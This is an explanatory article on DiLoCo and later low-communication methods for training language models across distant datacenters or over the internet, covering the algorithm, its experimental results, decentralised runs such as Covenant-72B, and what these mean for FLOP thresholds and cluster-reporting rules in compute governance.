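# DiLoCo: training AI models across distant datacenters, and what it means for compute governance

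## Why did training large AI models require one big datacenter, and why did regulators come to rely on that?

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), an algorithm for training large language models. It lets several groups of chips train one model over slow links, because the groups exchange updates about 500 times less often than they would in standard training. Before such methods, training a large model required chips that were close together, usually in a single datacenter.

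Policy analysts care about DiLoCo because many proposals for compute governance assume that the most powerful AI models can only be trained in a few enormous datacenters. Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and computing power ("compute") used to build it. Governments can find a datacenter that large, ask who owns it and count the machines inside. The assumption was sound for so long because of what the chips send each other during training.

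### What happens in a training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training starts with more or less random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how wrong its predictions were. They then calculate, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. This list of slopes is called the gradient. The chips then move every weight a small distance against its slope. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. Practical training methods refine this rule, but they all need the gradient.

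The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it takes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. It also assumes that an Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, achieves about 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, so developers have to spread the work over thousands of chips.

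The simplest way to spread it is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds an identical copy of the model and takes a different share of the batch. Each computes a gradient from its own share. The groups then average their gradients, and every copy applies the same average:

new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where g₁ to g_K are the gradients from the K copies. Suppose two copies find slopes of 0.4 and 0 for the weight in the example above. Both use the average, 0.2, and both end up at 0.48. Because the copies start out identical and always make the same change, they stay identical, and the result is the same as if one gigantic machine had processed the whole batch.

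But at every step, each copy has to send out its gradient and get the average back. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is as long as the model. No copy can start the next step until this exchange is over.

### Five thousand years on a home connection

In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, works out what this would mean over ordinary internet links. Its example is a model the size of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained v3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million, which comes to about 235,000 updates.

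With 32 bits for each number, one gradient is about 21 trillion bits. Each copy must upload one and download one, so double that. A typical home upload speed is 60 megabits per second, and at that speed:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

At that rate, sending the data for all 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, not counting the time spent computing. Epoch AI also calculated how large a model could be if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. The limit is about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth of the number in DeepSeek v3.

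Links inside a datacenter are much faster. When the US government defined a large AI cluster in 2023, it set the minimum link speed at 100 gigabits per second, nearly 1,700 times the speed of the home connection. The same exchange takes about seven minutes over one such link. That is still too slow, since 235,000 exchanges would take over three years, but a cluster uses many links at once. If each copy of the model is spread over a hundred links, each carrying a hundredth of the gradient, an exchange takes about four seconds and all the exchanges in the run take about twelve days. Chips can also send some of the data while they compute.

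Very fast links are practical within a building but get expensive over longer distances, so a developer with plenty of chips in scattered places could not simply combine them to train one model. This is why, as Sastry and colleagues observe, AI clusters typically sit in large datacenters.

### Why compute looked governable

Chips are attractive to regulate partly because data, algorithms and finished models are so hard to control. These are all information, which can spread at almost no cost once somebody publishes or steals it. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, far too few for a regulator to notice. Training a frontier model, however, requires a great deal of physical equipment.

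The standard version of this idea comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI datacenters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The largest facilities cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a grid connection. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 datacenters in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Detection has limits even when all the chips are in one place. A satellite image can reveal a datacenter without showing what runs in it, most large datacenters house mainly ordinary computing equipment, and a determined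 government could build underground.

Excludability means that whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, and that a chip in use by one customer is unavailable to others. Quantifiability means that officials can count chips and look up their speeds, and that a developer can total the operations in a training run. The supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing datacenter graphics chips when the paper came out.

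These properties depend on the single datacenter to different degrees. Supply chain concentration doesn't depend on it, because chips come from the same few factories wherever they end up. Basic excludability doesn't either, since it applies to individual chips. Quantifiability depends on it partly, because a chip's speed is the same anywhere, but totalling the compute used in a run shared by several sites requires someone who knows about all of them. Detectability depends on it most, and Sastry and colleagues warned in a footnote that training spread across many datacenters might undermine it. Later in the paper, they list progress in communication-efficient training among the trends slowly making compute less governable, though they still considered massively decentralised training on gaming chips technically infeasible.

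### Two kinds of rule

Lawmakers have used compute in two ways, and the location of the chips matters to only one of them.

A training threshold is the total training FLOP above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that total has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk, so its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

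California's threshold is ten times as high. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The law applies to a developer as soon as it begins training such a model, but most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. Those companies must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

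Neither threshold depends on where the operations take place, so a run of 10^26 FLOP has the same legal status whether it happens in one building or is spread across forty.

Cluster-reporting rules work differently, because they count hardware. The main example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order had a training threshold too, at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But it also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met every part of the test printed in the Federal Register (2023):

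- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through one another;
- its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was 10^20 operations per second.

The last figure corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed given earlier. At the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, such a cluster would pass the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in a little under six weeks. The order also applied the single-datacenter test to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the department set its own criteria, those companies were to report a foreign customer's training run only if it both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of this kind.

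In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to implement the order, and it dropped the single-datacenter condition (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second and raised the link speed threshold to more than 300 gigabits per second. Machines in two towns could therefore have counted as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were over the limits at the time.

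The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (US Code, Counsel Stack copy). Another order that month required officials to review everything the government had done under the first (Federal Register, 2025). The revoked order's cluster definition no longer has legal force, though it remains the clearest attempt by a government to define a rule in terms of a single datacenter. The rules still in place in the EU and California use total FLOP.

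### Two ways to leave the single datacenter

Training can spread out in two quite different ways, and the difference affects how regulators could respond. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the two should be kept separate, and say that policy discussions often conflate them.

Multi-site training means one developer training one model across several distant datacenters. The usual reason is electricity. The largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to obtain at one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither has said how far apart the sites were. A rich company can do this without DiLoCo by leasing unused fibre-optic cable between its sites to keep the copies of the model synchronised,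 but few others could afford to.

In decentralised training, many independent contributors train one model together over the internet. The motive is more often ideological, as the organisers want openly available models that no large company controls. An early example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on several continents. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as having no central coordinator, but they concede that no project had fully achieved that by 2025. Contributors on ordinary connections must cut communication, as the 5,000-year figure shows.

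Kryś and colleagues call multi-site training "distributed", a word engineers have long used for any training on more than one chip. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" both for training across a company's own datacenters and for training across volunteers' computers, so readers can easily mistake a finding about volunteers on home connections for one about Microsoft or Google. The difference is central to Epoch AI's view of the regulatory problem. It considers compute easy to track in a few massive datacenters, and also in a larger number of big ones joined by dedicated fibre, as long as a handful of companies own them. It is concerned about training across thousands of computers on the open internet, where compute would no longer be easy to track.

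## How does DiLoCo train one model with so little communication, and what did the 2023 experiments show?

Data parallelism needs an exchange at every step because the copies of the model have to stay identical. DiLoCo lets the copies drift apart. Each group of chips trains its own copy alone for several hundred steps, then the groups combine their changes and start again from a common model. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) calls such a group an island. The chips on an island have fast links to each other and slow links to the other islands.

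### One round of the algorithm

Training starts from one set of shared weights, which can be random or come from a partly trained model. A round then goes like this:

1. Each of the k islands copies the shared weights.
2. Each island takes H ordinary training steps on its own portion of the data, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and in most of the 2023 experiments H was 500.
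3. Each island subtracts its final weights from the shared weights it started with. The result is its outer gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model.
4. The islands send their outer gradients over the slow links, and the system averages them.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step.
6. The new shared weights go back to every island, and the next round begins.

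In symbols, with θ_shared for the shared weights and θ_i for the weights island i ends up with, the average in step 4 is

Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ_shared − θ_i)

The name "outer gradient" is an analogy. Ordinary training subtracts a gradient from the weights to reduce the error, and DiLoCo similarly subtracts Δ from the shared weights to move them towards the weights the islands reached. But Δ combines hundreds of steps, and Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that it is generally not the gradient of any function.

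DiLoCo uses two optimizers, which are rules for turning a gradient into a change in the weights. The inner one is AdamW, the standard choice for language models. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average of recent slopes and another of their squares, and sets the step size by dividing the first by the square root of the second. A weight therefore moves steadily when its slope keeps the same sign and hardly moves when the sign keeps changing. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages extreme values.

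Each island keeps its own running averages from one round to the next and never sends them. Douillard and colleagues found that synchronising them too tripled the data to transmit and brought no significant improvement.

The outer optimizer is gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. Momentum means that each update also draws on earlier ones, so the shared weights speed up when successive rounds agree and slow down when they disagree. The optimizer keeps a running total, u, which starts at zero. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, write out the update. With the settings from the 2023 paper, a momentum of 0.9 and an outer step size of 0.7, it is:

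u ← 0.9 × u + Δ

θ_shared ← θ_shared − 0.7 × (0.9 × u + Δ)

Nesterov's version differs from ordinary momentum in the extra Δ in the second line, which gives the newest round more influence.

Suppose there are two islands and the shared value of some weight is 0.50. After 500 inner steps, the first island has moved it to 0.44 and the second to 0.48. Their outer gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, so Δ is 0.04. Since u was zero, it is now 0.04 as well, and

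new weight = 0.50 − 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.50 − 0.0532 = 0.4468

Both islands start the next round from 0.4468, which is further from the previous starting weight than the plain average of their weights, 0.46. If Δ is 0.04 again in the next round, u grows to 0.076 and the weight moves by about 0.076. If the islands reverse direction instead and Δ is −0.04, the weight moves back by only about 0.031.

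### Where the method came from

Most of this came from earlier work. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced a similar method called federated averaging. They developed it for phones, whose owners might not want to upload their photos and messages. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the resulting weights. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients at every step.

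Averaging the weights of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on different examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a much lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. This is why every DiLoCo round begins by giving all the islands the same weights.

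In local SGD, several workers separately run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight against the slope of the error, and occasionally average their weights. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that on convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl, this method can learn as fast per step as data parallelism while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem.

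The outer optimizer came from *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020), in which Reddi, Charles and colleagues noticed that averaging the workers' weights is the same as subtracting Δ from the shared weights with a step size of 1. In the example above, 0.50 − 1 × 0.04 = 0.46. The server can therefore use a different step size or a more sophisticated update rule. DiLoCo follows their template, with AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer and a large H.

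Several older methods are therefore special cases of DiLoCo. With plain SGD as the outer optimizer and a step size of 1, it becomes federated averaging. If there is also only one outer step, at the end of training, the islands train separately and average their weights once, a method known as weight averaging or "souping". If H is 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD, each outer gradient is an ordinary gradient times the step size, so DiLoCo becomes standard data parallelism with a large batch, and raising H moves a run further from that.

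Earlier results gave little reason to expect that workers could take 500 inner steps between synchronisations. Douillard and colleagues knew of only one earlier method that used Nesterov momentum in the outer step, and its developers had tested it on a small one-layer language model with two workers that synchronised every 20 steps. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues had found that local SGD performed poorly on a large image-classification task, even when workers synchronised every 8 steps.

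### The main experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million weights on C4, a large collection of text from the web. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, they gave copies of the model to eight islands, which each trained for another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500 steps (H = 500). To make the task harder, they sorted C4 into clusters of similar text and gave each island a different cluster. The experiments used machines with 16 Nvidia A100 chips each, which were not necessarily all in the same region.

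The 2023 experiments measured results in perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, with lower values being better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/15 would have a perplexity of 15, as if it were guessing among 15 equally likely options.

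| Method | Compute and data | Training time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight islands | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many updates | 8× | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

The training times ignore communication. DiLoCo ended up slightly ahead of data parallelism with the same compute, after 128 exchanges instead of 64,000.

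The saving in data is easy to calculate. At 32 bits per number, an outer gradient for 150 million weights is 0.6 gigabytes. Each island sends one and receives the same amount back, so an exchange comes to 1.2 gigabytes per island:

- data parallelism: 64,000 × 1.2 GB ≈ 77 terabytes
- DiLoCo: 128 × 1.2 GB ≈ 154 gigabytes

On the home connection from the previous section, the first would take about four months and the second under six hours.

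In the last row of the table, one worker made eight times as many updates, one after another. It used the same compute as DiLoCo and reached a better perplexity, but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo uses compute and data less efficiently than this kind of sequential training.

### Was it really better than data parallelism?

DiLoCo probably doesn't outperform data-parallel training in general. Douillard and colleagues tuned DiLoCo's outer settings but left the ordinary training settings unchanged, so the data-parallel run, which used a batch eight times the usual size, may not have performed as well as it could have.

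The comparison also mixes two effects. DiLoCo communicates less, which should make the model worse, but it also adds an outer optimizer that the data-parallel run doesn't have. When the 2023 team applied DiLoCo to a single island, which has no others to communicate with, the model learned faster and ended up better than with ordinary training. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Rao and colleagues, 2025) later attributed most of DiLoCo's strength to the outer optimizer's momentum and found that DiLoCo performs best with only one worker. So the benefit of momentum can hide the harm from infrequent exchanges.

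Two later comparisons were less favourable. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) repeated the main experiment with a similar 150-million-weight model, starting from random weights. DiLoCo nearly matched data parallelism, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 13.68, but it only caught up at the very end of the 88,000 steps. With eight workers and half as many steps, it was significantly worse. The abstract of the paper's workshop version says DiLoCo is "not necessarily" a replacement for data parallelism, because it uses compute less efficiently in shorter runs.

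Charles and colleagues tuned the settings of both DiLoCo and data parallelism. With 180 million weights and the same amount of text, eight DiLoCo copies had a loss 2.3% higher than data parallelism, even though they synchronised every 30 steps, compared with every 500 in the 2023 experiment. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity was about 7% higher. Their runs were also far shorter, using 3.6 billion tokens, whereas the eight islands in the 2023 experiment processed about 268 billion between them, a very large amount for such a small model. Given what Jaghouar and colleagues saw, DiLoCo should look best in a run that long.

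Researchers still don't fully understand why the outer optimizer works so well. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nesterov momentum in the outer step can speed up learning per exchange, but again only for convex problems. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that with a single worker, results at first improve as H increases, although one would expect more frequent updates to work better.

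The 2023 results suggest that, for a small model and a long training run, exchanging data 500 times less often caused little or no loss in quality.

### Changing the conditions

Douillard and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what would break it.

**Fewer exchanges.** The 2023 experiments covered values of H from 50 to 2,000. More frequent exchanges generally gave better models, but with diminishing returns below H = 500. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% worse than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. Larger models may tolerate infrequent exchanges less well. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), taking 1,000 inner steps between exchanges made little difference to a model with 160 million weights but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion.

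**Different data on each island.** Training each island on a different kind of text barely changed the final result. Perplexity was 15.02 with clustered text and 15.08 with randomly divided text. With clustered text, the islands' outer gradients were less alike, as expected, and the model learned more slowly at first, but it had caught up by the end.

With clustered text, perplexity fell from 16.23 with one island to 15.18 with four and 15.02 with eight. It barely changed beyond that, at 14.91 with sixteen islands and 14.96 with sixty-four. Every island took the same number of steps, so the run with sixty-four used eight times as much compute as the run with eight but lowered perplexity by only 0.06. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) found that adding islands made DiLoCo worse when total compute was held fixed.

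When DiLoCo started from scratch, without the 24,000 ordinary steps at the start, the final perplexity was only about 0.1 worse. However, this run used about 30% more compute because all eight islands were working from the first step.

Nesterov momentum worked best of the outer optimizers tested. Plain SGD, which amounts to federated averaging, performed poorly. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, also performed poorly and was unstable.

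**Unreliable islands.** The team simulated network failures by randomly discarding outer gradients. An island whose outer gradient was lost kept training from its own weights for another 500 steps. Even when each island had a 50% chance of losing its outer gradient in every round, perplexity was only 2.1% worse with clustered text. In other runs, islands joined or left during training. A run that grew from one island to eight did about as well as one that shrank from eight to one, so total compute mattered but its timing made little difference.

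**Model size.** The team tested models with 60, 150 and 400 million weights. DiLoCo with eight islands improved perplexity by 4.3%, 7.5% and 7.5% respectively over a single worker with an eighth of the compute. The extra islands therefore remained useful as the model grew, but this comparison doesn't show whether DiLoCo kept pace with data parallelism.

Douillard and colleagues note that leading language models at the time had about a thousand times as many weights as the largest of these models. They expected DiLoCo to do even better at larger scales, because averaging weights seems to harm larger models less, but they had not tested this.

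### What "500 times less" means

The figure compares DiLoCo with data parallelism over the same number of steps. DiLoCo's islands exchange data 1/500 as often, so they also send 1/500 as much data in total. DiLoCo does not reduce the computation needed or the traffic within each island, because the chips there train in the usual way.

Each exchange is still as large as in ordinary training, because an outer gradient contains as many numbers as an ordinary one. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that the original method therefore needs the same peak bandwidth as data parallelism. The link is unused for 500 steps, then has to carry a full outer gradient at once while the chips wait. The 2023 team had already warned that this could saturate a network. They also found that they could discard half the numbers in each outer gradient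 with almost no loss of quality, which suggested that compression would help.

In the basic algorithm, no island can start a new round until every island has finished the current one, so one slow island delays the rest. Later variants, including *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), address this problem.

Finally, every island must hold and train a complete copy of the model. Adding islands speeds up training but doesn't reduce the equipment each one needs. DiLoCo also increases the memory required. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per weight (the weight itself and the two running averages). An island that also runs the outer optimizer stores five, because it adds the shared weight and the running total u.

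For a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, storing those five numbers for each weight at 32 bits apiece would take more than 13 terabytes. Its 235,000 updates would require 470 exchanges if H = 500 still worked at that scale, which no 2023 experiment tested. At about eight days each, those exchanges would take more than ten years on a home connection, compared with a little over two days on a single 100-gigabit link between two datacenters.

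## How far has low-communication training scaled since 2023?

Under the original DiLoCo, islands rarely exchanged updates, but each update was still as large as the model, and every island had to stop training during the exchange. Researchers have since found ways around both limits, and the largest models trained with low-communication methods have grown from 400 million weights to 72 billion.

### Sending less, and sending it steadily

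Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in January 2025, divides the model's layers into fragments and synchronises them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, the islands might exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 inner steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but the link never has to carry the whole model at once.

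Each island also keeps training for a few steps while a fragment it has sent is in transit, so its chips don't sit idle. By the time the result arrives, the island's own copy of the fragment has changed, so it blends the two versions, for instance by taking half of each. Finally, the islands send each number in 4 bits instead of 32, keeping only its sign and a power of two. They still do the averaging in 32 bits, and the team saw no loss of quality from the compression.

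In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion weights, data parallelism needed links of 100 to 300 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second. The bandwidth requirement hardly grows with model size, because the computing time per step rises faster than the number of weights, which leaves more time to send them. The actual training runs used models with up to 4 billion weights, on two islands of chips.

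Using fragments also saves chip memory, because only the fragment in transit needs its shared weights and running total on the AI chips. Those of the other fragments can be kept in cheaper memory. For a model with 100 billion weights, this cuts DiLoCo's extra demand on chip memory from 66% to about 2%.

SparseLoCo cuts the traffic much further by sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a large model over the internet (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each island divides its outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers, sends the 64 largest in each block and stores the rest. In the next round, it adds 95% of what it stored to the new outer gradient and again sends the 64 largest in each block.

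The island therefore eventually sends small but persistent changes. Suppose a weight's outer gradient is 0.01 in every round, and the island sends only values above 0.025. After one round it has stored 0.01. After two it has 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0195, and after three it has 0.0285, which it sends.

Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. Compared with sending the whole block at 32 bits per number, the saving is

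(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

Lidin and colleagues also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, so each island uploaded about 4,400 times less data than in data parallelism. Each upload for their 72-billion-weight model was about 2 gigabytes, which would take under five minutes on the home connection described earlier. Downloads were larger because every island fetched all the other islands' contributions.

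### Islands that don't wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every island to keep the same pace. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* relaxes this requirement by letting the islands agree only approximately, which keeps the chips busier but sometimes slows learning a little.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, released in April 2026, lets each island train at its own speed. Each island reports its progress to a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer needs reports from only a minimum number of islands, which was one in most of the experiments. If there is time, it waits slightly longer so more islands can take part. It then combines their versions, giving more weight to islands that have processed more text, and sends out the result. An island that has been offline catches up when it returns.

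*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a test with eight islands on two generations of Google chips, which ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight islands, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When it went ahead after a single report, useful time rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the short extra wait kept useful time at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0%.

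The main purpose of all this is to survive hardware failures. The team simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. The percentages show how much of the cluster's time went into useful training:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, unable to drop failed chips | 72% | 27% |
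| Data parallelism, able to drop failed chips | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 islands | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 islands | 99% | 93% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the new method's 88% with 27%. The fairer comparison is with 58%, because Google's Gemini team had already described a way to continue training on the remaining chips after a failure. The advantage is also much smaller at 150,000 chips.

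### The cost of adding islands

When total compute is fixed, adding islands generally makes the model worse. Charles and colleagues measured by how much in March 2025, for seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights and for one to eight islands. The table shows how DiLoCo's loss compared with that of data parallelism, for three of the sizes:

| Weights | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
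|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, as the 2023 team had expected. With two islands it disappears, and DiLoCo did better than data parallelism in further runs with 4 and 10 billion weights. Part of that advantage comes from the outer optimizer. DiLoCo on a single island had the lowest loss at every size. At 2.4 billion weights, the loss was about 1.5% higher with eight islands than with one.

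Small differences in loss can be expensive to make up. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one island to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get the same model. It then extends the pattern to 10,000 islands. Eight islands are three doublings from one, and 10,000 are about 13.3 doublings, so if every doubling multiplies the cost by the same factor, the total is

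1.5^(13.3 ÷ 3) ≈ 6 times

This calculation extrapolates to 10,000 islands from data that stop at eight. The true penalty could be lower, because it shrinks with model size and a run on 10,000 islands would presumably train a far larger model than any in the table. It could also be much higher. Charles and colleagues divided each batch among the islands, and if 10,000 islands shared DeepSeek v3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300 tokens per step. No experiment has shown whether DiLoCo works under such conditions. Epoch AI itself calls the calculation naive, and it is best treated as a rough illustration.

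### Between a company's own datacenters

Douillard reports that his team at Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which datacenters can often get from existing internet connections. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Data parallelism is very slow on such links because sending one gradient for this model, at 32 bits per weight, would take 77 seconds even at 5 gigabits per second.

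The announcement also includes average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism. These probably aren't scores for the 12-billion-weight model, because they closely match the technical paper's results for a model with 5 billion weights, which the team trained on a trillion tokens with simulated failures. In the same paper, models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights did about as well when trained on eight islands as with data parallelism. Together, these results are good evidence that training across islands preserves quality at this scale, but the models are far smaller than those at the frontier.

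A company could also use Decoupled DiLoCo to train on spare chips wherever it has them. In one test, the team temporarily doubled the number of islands, as if borrowing chips that other work left idle at night. The run finished in 25% less time with the same total compute. Data parallelism gained nothing from the extra chips, because it lost time copying the model to them and synchronising over longer distances.

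Companies with good links between datacenters have options other than DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, across two datacenters about 1,000 kilometres apart. Using 3,072 GPUs in total, the two sites trained it at over 96% of the speed of a single datacenter. NVIDIA attributes this to overlapping the traffic between the sites with the traffic inside them, and does not credit DiLoCo.

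DiLoCo is also becoming easier to use. On 19 August 2026, MaxText, an open-source library for training language models on GPUs and Google's TPU chips, added support for Streaming DiLoCo, including over slow links between distant sites. Developers who use the library no longer have to write their own version from a research paper.

### Over the open internet

Decentralised projects have used these methods to train larger models than any Google has reported. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, used DiLoCo with few changes. Contributors supplied up to 14 machines with 112 H100 chips in total. The machines took 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent each number in 8 bits. According to Epoch AI, they trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising.

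Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026, had 72 billion weights and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so it used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about a twentieth of the EU's training threshold.

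Covenant used 30 inner steps between synchronisations and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used 24, compared with 500 in the 2023 experiments. Developers now tend to synchronise more often and limit traffic by compressing or spreading out what they send.

Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, but each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips to hold the whole model. About 20 contributors took part at a time. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, puts the total at around 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

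Unlike Google, Covenant let strangers contribute, and some of them might send useless or harmful updates. A program called a validator tested a sample of these updates, or outer gradients, by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the model's predictions improved. The system also assigned each contributor particular data. If an update helped more on random text than on the assigned text, the contributor may have copied someone else's work, so the validator marked the update down. The system rewarded useful contributions through a blockchain called Bittensor.

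Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, and LLM360's K2, both trained in ordinary datacenters. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
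| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | Datacenter | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Datacenter | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

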